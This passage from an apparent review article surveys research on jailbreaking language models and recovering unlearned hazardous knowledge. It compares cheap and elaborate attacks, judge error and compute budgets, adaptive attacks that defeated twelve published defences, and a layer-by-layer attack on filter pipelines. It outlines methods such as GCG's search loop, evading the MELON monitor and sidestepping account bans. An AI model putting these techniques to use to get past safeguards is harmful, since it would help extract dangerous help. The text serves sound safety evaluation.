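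The models, requests and judges differed between the Llama and Kimi tests, so wording may not fully explain the difference in results. Kuo and colleagues also found that their generic phrase worked better on smaller models, raising the success rate from 16% to 37% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They mention that a more carefully chosen opening might do better. Their weak result shouldn't reassure anyone about prefilling in general, because they tested a poor version of the attack.

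### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so attackers can still extract it with prefilling or abliteration. Machine unlearning is further training intended to remove the knowledge itself. If it worked, removing the model's refusals would not give attackers that knowledge.

Researchers often check whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons of mass destruction. A model that has lost the knowledge should do little better than guessing. But a low score can also mean that the model still has the knowledge and no longer uses it, so testers try to recover the knowledge to find out which is true.

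Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, restored most of the hazardous abilities that unlearning was meant to remove, with very little effort. They attacked models treated with RMU, then a leading unlearning method, which disrupts a model's internal representation of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on just ten examples unrelated to those subjects was enough. Removing certain internal directions, much as abliteration does, also worked. They also found that jailbreaks which earlier studies had reported as useless against unlearning could work if applied carefully.

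The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that removing directions raised the score on the biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. A more elaborate attack could hardly have recovered more.

The more usual test is a relearning attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the material it was supposed to forget. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research in which such attacks recovered more than 88% of the unlearned knowledge. Unlike the attack that used ten unrelated examples, these attacks require suitable dangerous material. People can also undo unlearning by accident when they fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) traces this effect to syntax, the way sentences are built, which would help explain why the training text doesn't have to be about the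 forgotten subject.

Developers of newer unlearning methods have mostly tried to make the forgetting harder to reverse. One explanation for the weakness of older methods, such as the commonly used negative preference optimisation (NPO), is that they stop at a narrow minimum of the training loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to undo the forgetting. Some newer methods therefore train the model so that it still can't answer after the small weight change that would best restore the knowledge.

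*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) looks for plateaus in this landscape and tests the result on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. When the attacker had 60 examples of the forgotten biology material, the unlearning score for plain NPO fell from 0.74 to 0.37. With the new method added, the score after the attack was 0.64. These scores appear to be the share of questions the model gets wrong. If so, plain NPO went from guessing to about 63% correct, close to full recovery, while the improved version got about 36% right. The method improves resistance to relearning, but this test doesn't settle whether the model would survive the removal of internal directions, and SEAM shows that a defence against fine-tuning can fail badly there.

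*KUDA* (2026) tested another new method against quantization, an even easier way to recover unlearned knowledge. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and it can bring back unlearned knowledge as a side effect. *KUDA* found no evident recovery, but at least some of its attack tests used books and news articles, so the method may do less well on weapons knowledge.

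Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning at that scale takes far more effort than using ten examples, so it is no longer a low-effort attack. However, developers have to decide on the filtering before training, and filtering can't stop an attacker from giving the model a dangerous document to work with.

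Removing material from training data may also work less well for skills than for facts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data before releasing the weights. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out a lot of hacking without having read about it, and FAR.AI's short opening got past the refusals that were supposed to block use of the remaining skills.

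## Comparing cheap and elaborate attacks on equal terms

In several of the studies so far, repeating a request or pasting in a template worked about as well as an elaborate attack. But researchers often gave the two kinds of attack different numbers of attempts, or used a judge that nobody had checked. Some of the results change when researchers correct for these problems.

### When two success rates can be compared

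Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing attack success rates to comparing results in a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug survive for three. These figures can't show which drug is better, because they cover different lengths of time. Two attack success rates are comparable only if they are meant to measure the same thing and each measures it accurately.

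In a published result on Llama 2 13B, an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG, a gradient-based search, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation sends the plain request under 49 randomness settings, eight times each, and picks the most promising of the 392 answers. GCG got one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better. A fairer test would also have judged answers to 392 of the prompts that GCG produces during its search.

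The researchers then checked whether the randomness settings mattered. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting, using two Llama 2 models. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

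They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks on the same requests with about 50 attempts each. The template-and-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues did best on this model, at 88%, and most others scored below 60%. That study had tried each plain request only once, and 31% succeeded.

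The 83% and 88% aren't quite comparable either, because the two studies used different judges, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. The requests also came from the set that included the question about dating apps, and the researchers found that only one of the ten requests in its political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Some of the 83% may also be incoherent answers that the judge accepted, because the temperature was set to 2.0. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), repeated plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B worked best near temperature 1, and success dropped sharply above that because the answers became incoherent.

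### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B with 50 harmful requests. They scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no listed refusal phrase. A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score. Finally, the language model Qwen3-30B rates how specific and convincing each answer is, using a published rubric called StrongREJECT.

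The table shows the average success rate across the three models, in percent. The second column gives the number of answers per request that counted towards the result.

| Attack | Answers considered | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 4 | 96 | 63 | 3 |
| PAIR | 3 | 91 | 46 | 21 |
| Repeated rewriting by the target itself | 5 | 88 | 15 | 23 |
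| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1 | 66 | 0 | 37 |
| GCG | 1 | 66 | 21 | 27 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 1 | 63 | 7 | 37 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 5 | 62 | 7 | 53 |
| Examples of a model complying | 1 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Plain request | 1 | 13 | 1 | 8 |

Translation ranks first under two of the judges and last under the third. The classifier scored translation at 63% and DeepInception at 0%, so it isn't just stricter than keyword matching or looser than the Qwen3 judge. A tester could therefore make almost any of these attacks look good or bad by choosing the judge.

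The Qwen3 judge is probably the best of the three, but nobody has validated it for this task. The same model wrote the persuasive rewrites that it ranked first. On Vicuna, it passed all 50 rewrites, while the classifier passed nine. The researchers acknowledge that the model judged its own rewrites, and they do not claim statistical significance.

Changing how many attempts each attack got also reversed a ranking. In the main test on Vicuna, the rewriting attack ran five searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64% with the Qwen3 judge, while DeepInception got a single answer and scored 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fewer answers. It does show that the original 32-point lead depended on how the researchers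 set up the two attacks.

The judge mattered just as much in their test of a hundred plain repeats on Llama 2. The 50% success rate came from the Qwen3 judge, while the classifier gave 80% and keyword matching 100%. The 100% means that every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, but some of those answers were a jumble of words related to the request.

### How extra attempts magnify a judge's mistakes

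A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can pass a failure. If α is the true share of successes and each request gets one answer, the expected result is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly passes.

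Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each help with half of the requests, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Suppose the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first model's answers, and rates of 76% and 16% on the second's. The measured attack success rate will be 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, although they are equally safe. The same can happen with two attacks on one model, since the judge may make more errors on an attack that produces garbled answers.

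Repeated attempts make false positives much worse, because a single one makes the whole request count as a success. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in *N* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − FPR)^*N*.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a judge whose false positive rate is only 1%, an attack that makes 50 attempts per request would have a measured success rate of about 39.5%, even if every answer was a failure. With the same judge, an elaborate attack that submits one answer per request would score 1%. The repeated attack would look about forty times as effective even though neither attack works.

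Real judges make more mistakes than that. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge, JADES, counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. At 3.9%, the formula gives an 86% chance of at least one false success in 50 failed attempts.

That estimate is too pessimistic for most tests, because the 3.9% comes from a set with no refusals. Most failures in a repeated-request test are flat refusals, which a judge seldom mistakes for successes. If only one failed answer in ten is not a refusal, the effective FPR falls to 0.39%, and 50 attempts produce a false success for about 18% of requests. That error would still be large enough to determine the outcome of many published comparisons.

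*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open-weight models, collected 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, and had people label them. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of these answers, or 22%, were harmful. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but its description of the scores fits the counts. In one comparison, best-of-N went from the highest success rate of any attack to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real.

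The title comes from a further test, in which four other judges did little better than chance. All the answers in that test had already got past one judge, so they were unusually hard cases. The four judges might not do as badly on a normal mixture of refusals and harmful answers.

Multiplying by precision is also too harsh when a request has several flagged answers, because only one of them has to be real. At 22% precision, ten flagged answers have a 92% chance of including at least one real one, if the mistakes are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

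Beyer, Scholten and colleagues made a similar correction and found a much smaller effect. Two people checked 400 flagged answers. The judge had correctly flagged 59% of those from tests with one answer per request, and 54% of those from the riskiest cases, where it had flagged only one answer out of many. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the correction lowered the success rate from 32% to 25% with one answer per request, but only from 65% to 62% with 50, because most successful requests had several flagged answers. The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, so it may be too small if a judge misreads every answer on some subject in the same way.

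A tester can avoid most of this by reading the flagged answers. Hughes and colleagues did, so false positives can't explain much of the 89% success rate they reported for best-of-N on GPT-4o. When there are too many answers to read, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues suggest checking about 100 for each new attack or defence (*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, 2025). They compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that measured success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks.

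### Counting operations instead of attempts

Giving two attacks the same number of attempts doesn't make them equally expensive. An attacker can send a template in an instant, while GCG may run the model hundreds of thousands of times to prepare one message. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches for a suffix that makes the model agree to a request. It needs a copy of the model's weights and works as follows:

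1. Add a suffix of about 20 placeholder tokens to the request, and choose an agreeable opening that the model should produce.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how replacing each suffix token would change the probability of that opening, and make a shortlist of promising replacements for each position.
3. Pick a few hundred single replacements from the shortlist at random, and run the model on each resulting prompt.
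4. Keep the one that makes the opening most likely, and go back to step 2.

With the usual settings of 512 candidates and 500 steps, GCG takes 256,000 forward passes, or runs of the model, for each request. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compares this with roughly 60,000 for PAIR, excluding the judge. But each forward pass in GCG processes a whole prompt of perhaps 100 tokens, while each one in PAIR produces a single new token. GCG therefore processes about 430 times as many tokens, not counting the text that PAIR's models read. GCG can also do well with far fewer steps, so the default settings make it look less efficient than it is.

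Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put different attacks on one scale by counting arithmetic operations. For a model with *N* parameters and a text of *L* tokens, a forward pass takes about

2*NL* operations

because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing a gradient also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as many. The researchers add up the operations of the target, the attacker model and the judge, and report them in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

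The totals give a risk-compute curve, which plots the average number of operations used per request against the share of requests that have succeeded, for each limit from one to ten steps. An attack stops using compute once it succeeds. The compute to 50% risk is the average number of operations per request at the first limit where at least half the requests have succeeded. It is infinite if fewer than half succeed within ten steps.

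The table shows this figure, in TFLOPs, for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests. The template attack picks at random from eight well-known disguises.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |

On the largest model, GCG used about 17 times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half the requests. Its success rate after ten steps was also the lowest, at 73%, compared with 94% for the templates and 97% for PAIR. GCG was clearly a waste of effort for an attacker who wants something harmful from a small, lightly protected model.

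The result is much weaker evidence of what GCG can do with a proper compute budget. Each GCG step in this experiment evaluates 128 candidates and computes a gradient, which the researchers count as three more forward passes. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, that is 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or about 183 TFLOPs, so the 400 TFLOPs in the table correspond to roughly two steps. Other researchers typically run GCG for 250 or 500 steps. After two steps, GCG has replaced at most two of its 20 placeholder tokens, so many of those early successes probably came from requests that the model would have answered anyway. A control with repeated plain requests could have tested this.

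Larger models also take more computation to attack because they take more computation to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the 7B model as on the 0.5B one, but the larger model uses about 15 times as much per token, which accounts for most of the increase. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model was harder to break.

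The compute totals for the lighter attacks are slightly inconsistent. According to the paper, the judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per answer. That comes to 32 TFLOPs, more than the 23 TFLOPs reported for the whole template attack. The mismatch is too small to change GCG's position, but it makes the difference between templates and PAIR less certain. Judging can also use most of the compute in a light attack, and a person who reads the answers doesn't need a judge model.

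Operations are an imperfect measure of effort. Ten steps of GCG took one to three minutes of GPU time per request, compared with 9 to 18 seconds for the other two attacks, but few attackers would care about the difference. They would care more that GCG requires the model's weights and knowledge of how to run the search. Attackers who lack the weights can search for a suffix on a model they do have and use it on the target, but suffixes from Qwen2.5 0.5B succeeded on only 15% of requests against Qwen3 8B.

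Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters and no attacks designed around a particular defence. They list larger models, bigger budgets and closed frontier models as future work. They also used old templates of a kind that companies have since trained their models to resist.

### Results with matched budgets

An outsider can't count the operations inside a closed model, and is more likely to run into account bans than a shortage of computing power. *Fair ASR* therefore limits the number of messages to the target. The researchers gave 11 attacks up to 100 messages for each of 200 harmful requests. Fixed templates got only one message per request, since sending it again at temperature 0 would add little. The table shows the percentage success rates of seven of the attacks.

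| Attack | Average over five models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, 8 templates | 24 | 34 |
| CipherChat, 5 templates | 89 | 96 |
| CodeAttack, 8 templates | 91 | 89 |
| Best-of-N (random character changes) | 81 | 55 |
| PAIR | 61 | 79 |
| TAP | 70 | 85 |
| ReNeLLM | 99 | 99 |

Two of the three template sets beat PAIR and TAP on average with no more than eight messages. ReNeLLM, which uses an attacker model to rewrite the request and put it inside another task, did even better. It needed about four messages per request, but it made many calls to the attacker model first.

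Some of the rankings depended on the message budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five messages, but best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. On GPT-4o, best-of-N was still far behind PAIR and TAP after 100 messages. Best-of-N's random changes may therefore be a good substitute for an attacker model on some targets and a poor one on others.

Two features of the test probably favour the simpler attacks. The attacker model had only 7 billion parameters, and Panfilov and colleagues found that weak attacker models do badly against stronger targets. All the scores also come from one automated judge, Llama Guard 4, and each of best-of-N's 100 attempts was another chance for the judge to make a mistake. The templates had far fewer chances, so their good results are less likely to be due to repetition, but the judge could still misread the unusual answers they produce.

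Beyer, Scholten and colleagues make the most direct comparison of plain repetition with gradient search. On Llama 3.1 8B, one step of GCG, the gradient search, takes about as much computation as generating 92 answers, so a 250-step search is equivalent to about 23,000 answers. The table shows success rates, in percent, on 100 requests. The paper reports two sets of GCG results that don't agree, so the table gives the range. The last two models in the table have extra safety training.

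| Target | Plain request, 1 answer | Plain request, 100 answers | Plain request, 1,000 answers | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 32 | 45 | 20–25 | 73–87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 44 | 61 | 32–37 | 65–79 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2–3 | 11–12 |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 0 | 4 | 9 | 4–6 | 37–52 |

On the first two models, a hundred plain requests did better than GCG with its usual single answer, using less than 1% of the computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, a thousand plain requests came fairly close to GCG with 50 answers, using about 4% of the computation. These rates include the judge's false positives, which probably inflate the plain-request results most at 1,000 answers. Even so, taking only one answer from GCG seems to be a poor use of an attacker's resources.

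On the "deeply aligned" Llama 2, by contrast, a thousand plain requests reached only 9%, compared with at least 37% for GCG with 50 answers. GCG still had a far larger computing budget, but making ten times as many plain requests raised their result only from 4% to 9%. GCG's search seems to have found something that repetition would take a very long time to match, if it ever did.

Elaborate attacks do better in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured compute by counting operations and tested attacks on ten open-weight models, all with a safety-focused system prompt. Random search, which Andriushchenko and colleagues combined with a handwritten template, had an average success rate of 89%, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. When the researchers added a filter that blocks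 unnatural text and adapted every attack to it, the rates were 82% for random search, 24% for GCG and 13% for PAIR.

This contradicts the idea that an attacker model can generally replace a search, at least for PAIR on these models. But random search starts from an expert's template, and Boreiko and colleagues don't separate how much the template contributes from how much the search does. Their main comparison also doesn't test repeated plain requests, so it can't show how much of the gap a patient, unskilled attacker could close.

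Even with matched budgets, testers also have to choose which version of an attack to test. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that the best single setting of PAIR fails on requests that succeed under other settings. An attacker can try several settings, so a tester who reports only one will understate what PAIR can do.

The evidence is strongest for repeated plain requests. They often beat an optimised attack that submits one answer, and human checks suggest that judge error explains only part of this. On a lightly protected model, they can also do nearly as well as a search that uses far more resources, though this does not hold for every model with extra safety training. The evidence that templates match attacker models is weaker, because it depends on an automated judge and a small attacker model. None of these studies supports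 a general claim that low-effort attacks are as good as elaborate ones, and none of the matched comparisons here includes the largest companies' current products.

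## Where cheap attacks fail and stronger ones succeed

Some defences stop most low-effort attacks but still fail against stronger ones. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to derail its answer once the answer turns harmful. When Beyer, Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B with this defence, neither repeating each request unchanged a thousand times nor using the GCG attack succeeded on more than 12% of requests. Nasr and colleagues had a 100% success rate against the same defence with an attacker model that learned from the results of its own attempts. The two tests used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

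### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Circuit Breakers was one of 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. For each defence, they adapted the method they thought most likely to work. The table shows 11 of the results.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
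| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Trains the model to resist | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

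The twelfth, Data Sentinel, checks whether untrusted text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The researchers evaded it every time and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

Most of these defences had looked nearly perfect in their original tests. Fixed sets of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Judge error can't explain the higher success rates of stronger attacks, because the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. However, ten of the 12 tests were about planted instructions that hijack a model. Only the tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers used requests for harmful help, so the study provides limited evidence about such requests.

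None of the attack methods was new in principle. They all repeat the same loop:

1. Write several candidate attacks.
2. Try them on the defended system and score the results.
3. Keep the most promising candidates.
4. Use the scores to write a better batch.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes the candidates, and the program adjusts the model's weights to favour candidates like those that score well. In the search version, a language model rewrites the best candidates so far. The gradient version chooses replacement tokens much as GCG does, but the researchers consider such attacks unreliable on language models and generally recommend the others. The fourth version was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

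Adapting an attack to a defence can raise its success rate, as it did against MELON. This defence runs an agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the action as caused by planted text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without using any information about the defence, because some of its texts happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers described the defence to the attacker model, it soon wrote texts that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

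The human participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. They broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search attack broke 69% and a static attack broke none. But a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the 100% reflects the group's combined success and is little evidence of how a typical participant would compare with the search attack. It does show that the search missed attacks that people could find.

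Nasr and colleagues object to two common ways of testing defences. The first is to reuse a fixed set of old jailbreaks. Developers often build a defence using similar examples, so a good score may only mean that it handles the attacks it was built around. That is still useful in most machine learning, where future cases tend to resemble familiar ones, but an attacker can deliberately pick something unfamiliar. The second is to run a general-purpose attack such as GCG or TAP with a small budget and without adapting it to the defence. A low-effort baseline often does one or both, so the criticism applies to it directly.

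The researchers don't say how much effort a real attacker would need. Their attackers had a lot of computing power, and some had information that outsiders often lack, such as a filter's confidence score for each attempt. The researchers say they were testing whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. In their view, a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a defence, but someone estimating how many people could misuse a product also needs to know how much effort and computing power an attack takes.

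### A pipeline that stopped every ready-made attack

Large companies now tend to place several safeguards around a model, so an attacker has to get past all of them. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built an open version of such a pipeline in *STACK* (2025). One filter reads the request, Qwen3-14B answers it, and a second filter reads the answer. The best filters were copies of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, given instructions and a few examples. They did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same model specifically for filtering.

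The researchers tried three ready-made attacks: best-of-N, ReNeLLM, and PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. PAP had 40 attempts per request. On ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use, none of the three succeeded on any request against the Gemma 2 pipeline. PAP did better on a broader set, probably because many of those requests were ambiguous and persuasive rewriting could make them look innocent. Whether a pipeline passes a low-effort test can therefore depend on which requests are used.

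STACK, the attack the researchers built for this kind of pipeline, succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. It develops a separate piece of text to defeat each component and then joins the pieces. The attacker needs to know which component blocked each failed attempt, but doesn't need access to any component's internals.

Attackers need far fewer attempts if they can work on a layered defense one layer at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three layers independently stops 99% of attempts. One attempt has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, of passing all three, so an attacker who tries complete attacks at random needs a million attempts on average. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time and keep whatever works needs only about 300, because the roughly 100 attempts needed for each layer are added together instead of multiplied.

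Real layers are harder to attack separately. STACK's pieces of text interfered with each other, so it did worse than PAP when there were no filters to defeat. The 71% was also the best result from four finished attacks, and the other results varied. But the attacker's job was harder than usual, because the researchers had set the filters to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate.

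Developing the attack took 507 hours on H100 GPUs, which would cost about $1,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A second version took only 15 GPU-hours, or about $30, and succeeded on 33% of requests with 40 attempts per request. The researchers developed its text against a different pipeline that they controlled before using it on the target. However, they chose the best pieces by testing them on the target's separate components, which a real outsider might not be able to do. Neither price includes the work of people who know how to design such an attack. Still, the computing needed to break the pipeline cost far less than a reader might have inferred from the 0%.

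McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately. They recommend making every refusal look the same, so that attackers can't tell which layer stopped them. This would prevent the first version of STACK but not the second, which doesn't rely on that information.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's protection against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

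Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, gave further comparisons in a talk. The table combines them with the report's figures.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests or biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

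A low-effort baseline that included public jailbreaks would probably have broken the system that took the expert 10 minutes, since the expert only had to find and apply an existing attack. It would probably have failed against the system that took seven hours, though the institute eventually broke that one and every other system it had tested.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls the time taken to break a safeguard "a pretty rough metric". It excludes the two years his team had already spent learning to break models, and the team keeps getting better. If the team becomes twice as fast while a safeguard becomes twice as hard to break, the measured time stays the same. Luck must also affect the measured time when there is only one successful search per system.

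The testers may also know far more than an outsider. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It switched off some protections so the testers could examine the rest separately. UK AISI says a novice would need much longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. The measure is therefore better for comparing safeguards than for predicting how long a criminal would take.

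The institute has continued to jailbreak new models in 2026. It developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and this worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking the final version, The Decoder reports.

Tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, had similar results. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked during long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks it was told about, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

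OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one A100, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Some of that search may have come after the institute's tests, so the results don't allow a clean comparison of human and automated attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's random combinations of public techniques found nothing against GPT-5.6 Sol either, though OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks from the earlier rounds by then.

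The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 came from a test about hacking, while the seven-hour result of 2025 came from one about biology. Companies have invested more in protection in biology, and harmful requests there have fewer innocent uses, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards have got worse.

### Why some systems resist cheap attacks

More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a difficult science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' investment in them, which would also explain why protection is uneven. A company may build a separate filter for biological requests and rely on refusal training for other subjects. Even within a protected subject, the institute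 found that a model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Layered filters are probably the main reason low-effort attacks fail against some systems. Random character changes may get a model to comply by luck, but the attack still fails if one filter catches the request or another catches the answer. A template written to persuade a chatbot often does nothing to hide harmful content from a separate model that only classifies text. Many of the low-effort attacks that succeeded in earlier tests faced no such filters, either because researchers ran an open-weight model directly or because the company hadn't added them.

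Training against public attacks probably explains why the best-known templates did so badly against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but it may not protect a model from other attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign both train models on example attacks, and both failed against new ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training helped only if developers kept generating strong new attacks against the model as it learned.

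OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that improvement may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI designed its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them.

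The system card includes two tests of whether Astra has only learned to recognise familiar attacks. An attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used for training wrote half of the fixed prompts. OpenAI also ran adaptive attackers, likewise not used in training, that respond to the model over several messages. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, Astra passes only if its responses to all *n* are safe. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which is better evidence than the fixed prompts alone would be. The tests left out the filters and other safeguards in the finished product, so they measure only the model.

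Monitoring and account bans mainly affect attackers who need many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the company bans an account after 20 attempts. An attacker then has an 18% chance of succeeding with each account and needs five or six accounts on average. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky, so later attempts may be less likely to work. A skilled attacker can avoid much of this by developing an attack on another system, as in the second version of STACK, and sending only the finished text to the target.

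A baseline run without monitoring, or with special access that switches off account bans, may make low-effort attacks look more dangerous than they are in practice. But monitoring does little to stop a public template that works on the first try.

### The danger of a false sense of security

The main objection to a low-effort baseline is that a developer can pass it and then present the safeguard as secure. Nasr and colleagues found that defences which report near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks "are often among the easiest ...", though a reader could easily have taken the original results of the defences they attacked as evidence of safety. If passing becomes a goal, developers can also train against the test until its result means very little.

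Supporters can reply that the baseline is only meant to rule safeguards out, and that a safeguard that passes must still be tested against stronger attacks. Nasr and colleagues likewise call robustness to their own automated attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

Passing the baseline might be only weak evidence that a safeguard is strong, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 20 of 100 safeguards are strong and 80 are weak, and that every strong one passes while half of the weak ones fail. The baseline then correctly identifies 40 weak safeguards with little effort. But 60 safeguards pass, and only 20 of them are strong, so a pass raises the chance that a safeguard is strong from 20% to 33%.

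Now suppose developers train against the baseline, and only eight of the 80 weak safeguards still fail. A failure is as conclusive as before, but the test now misses 90% of the weak safeguards. Only about 22% of the 92 safeguards that pass are strong, so a pass is now almost worthless as evidence of strength.

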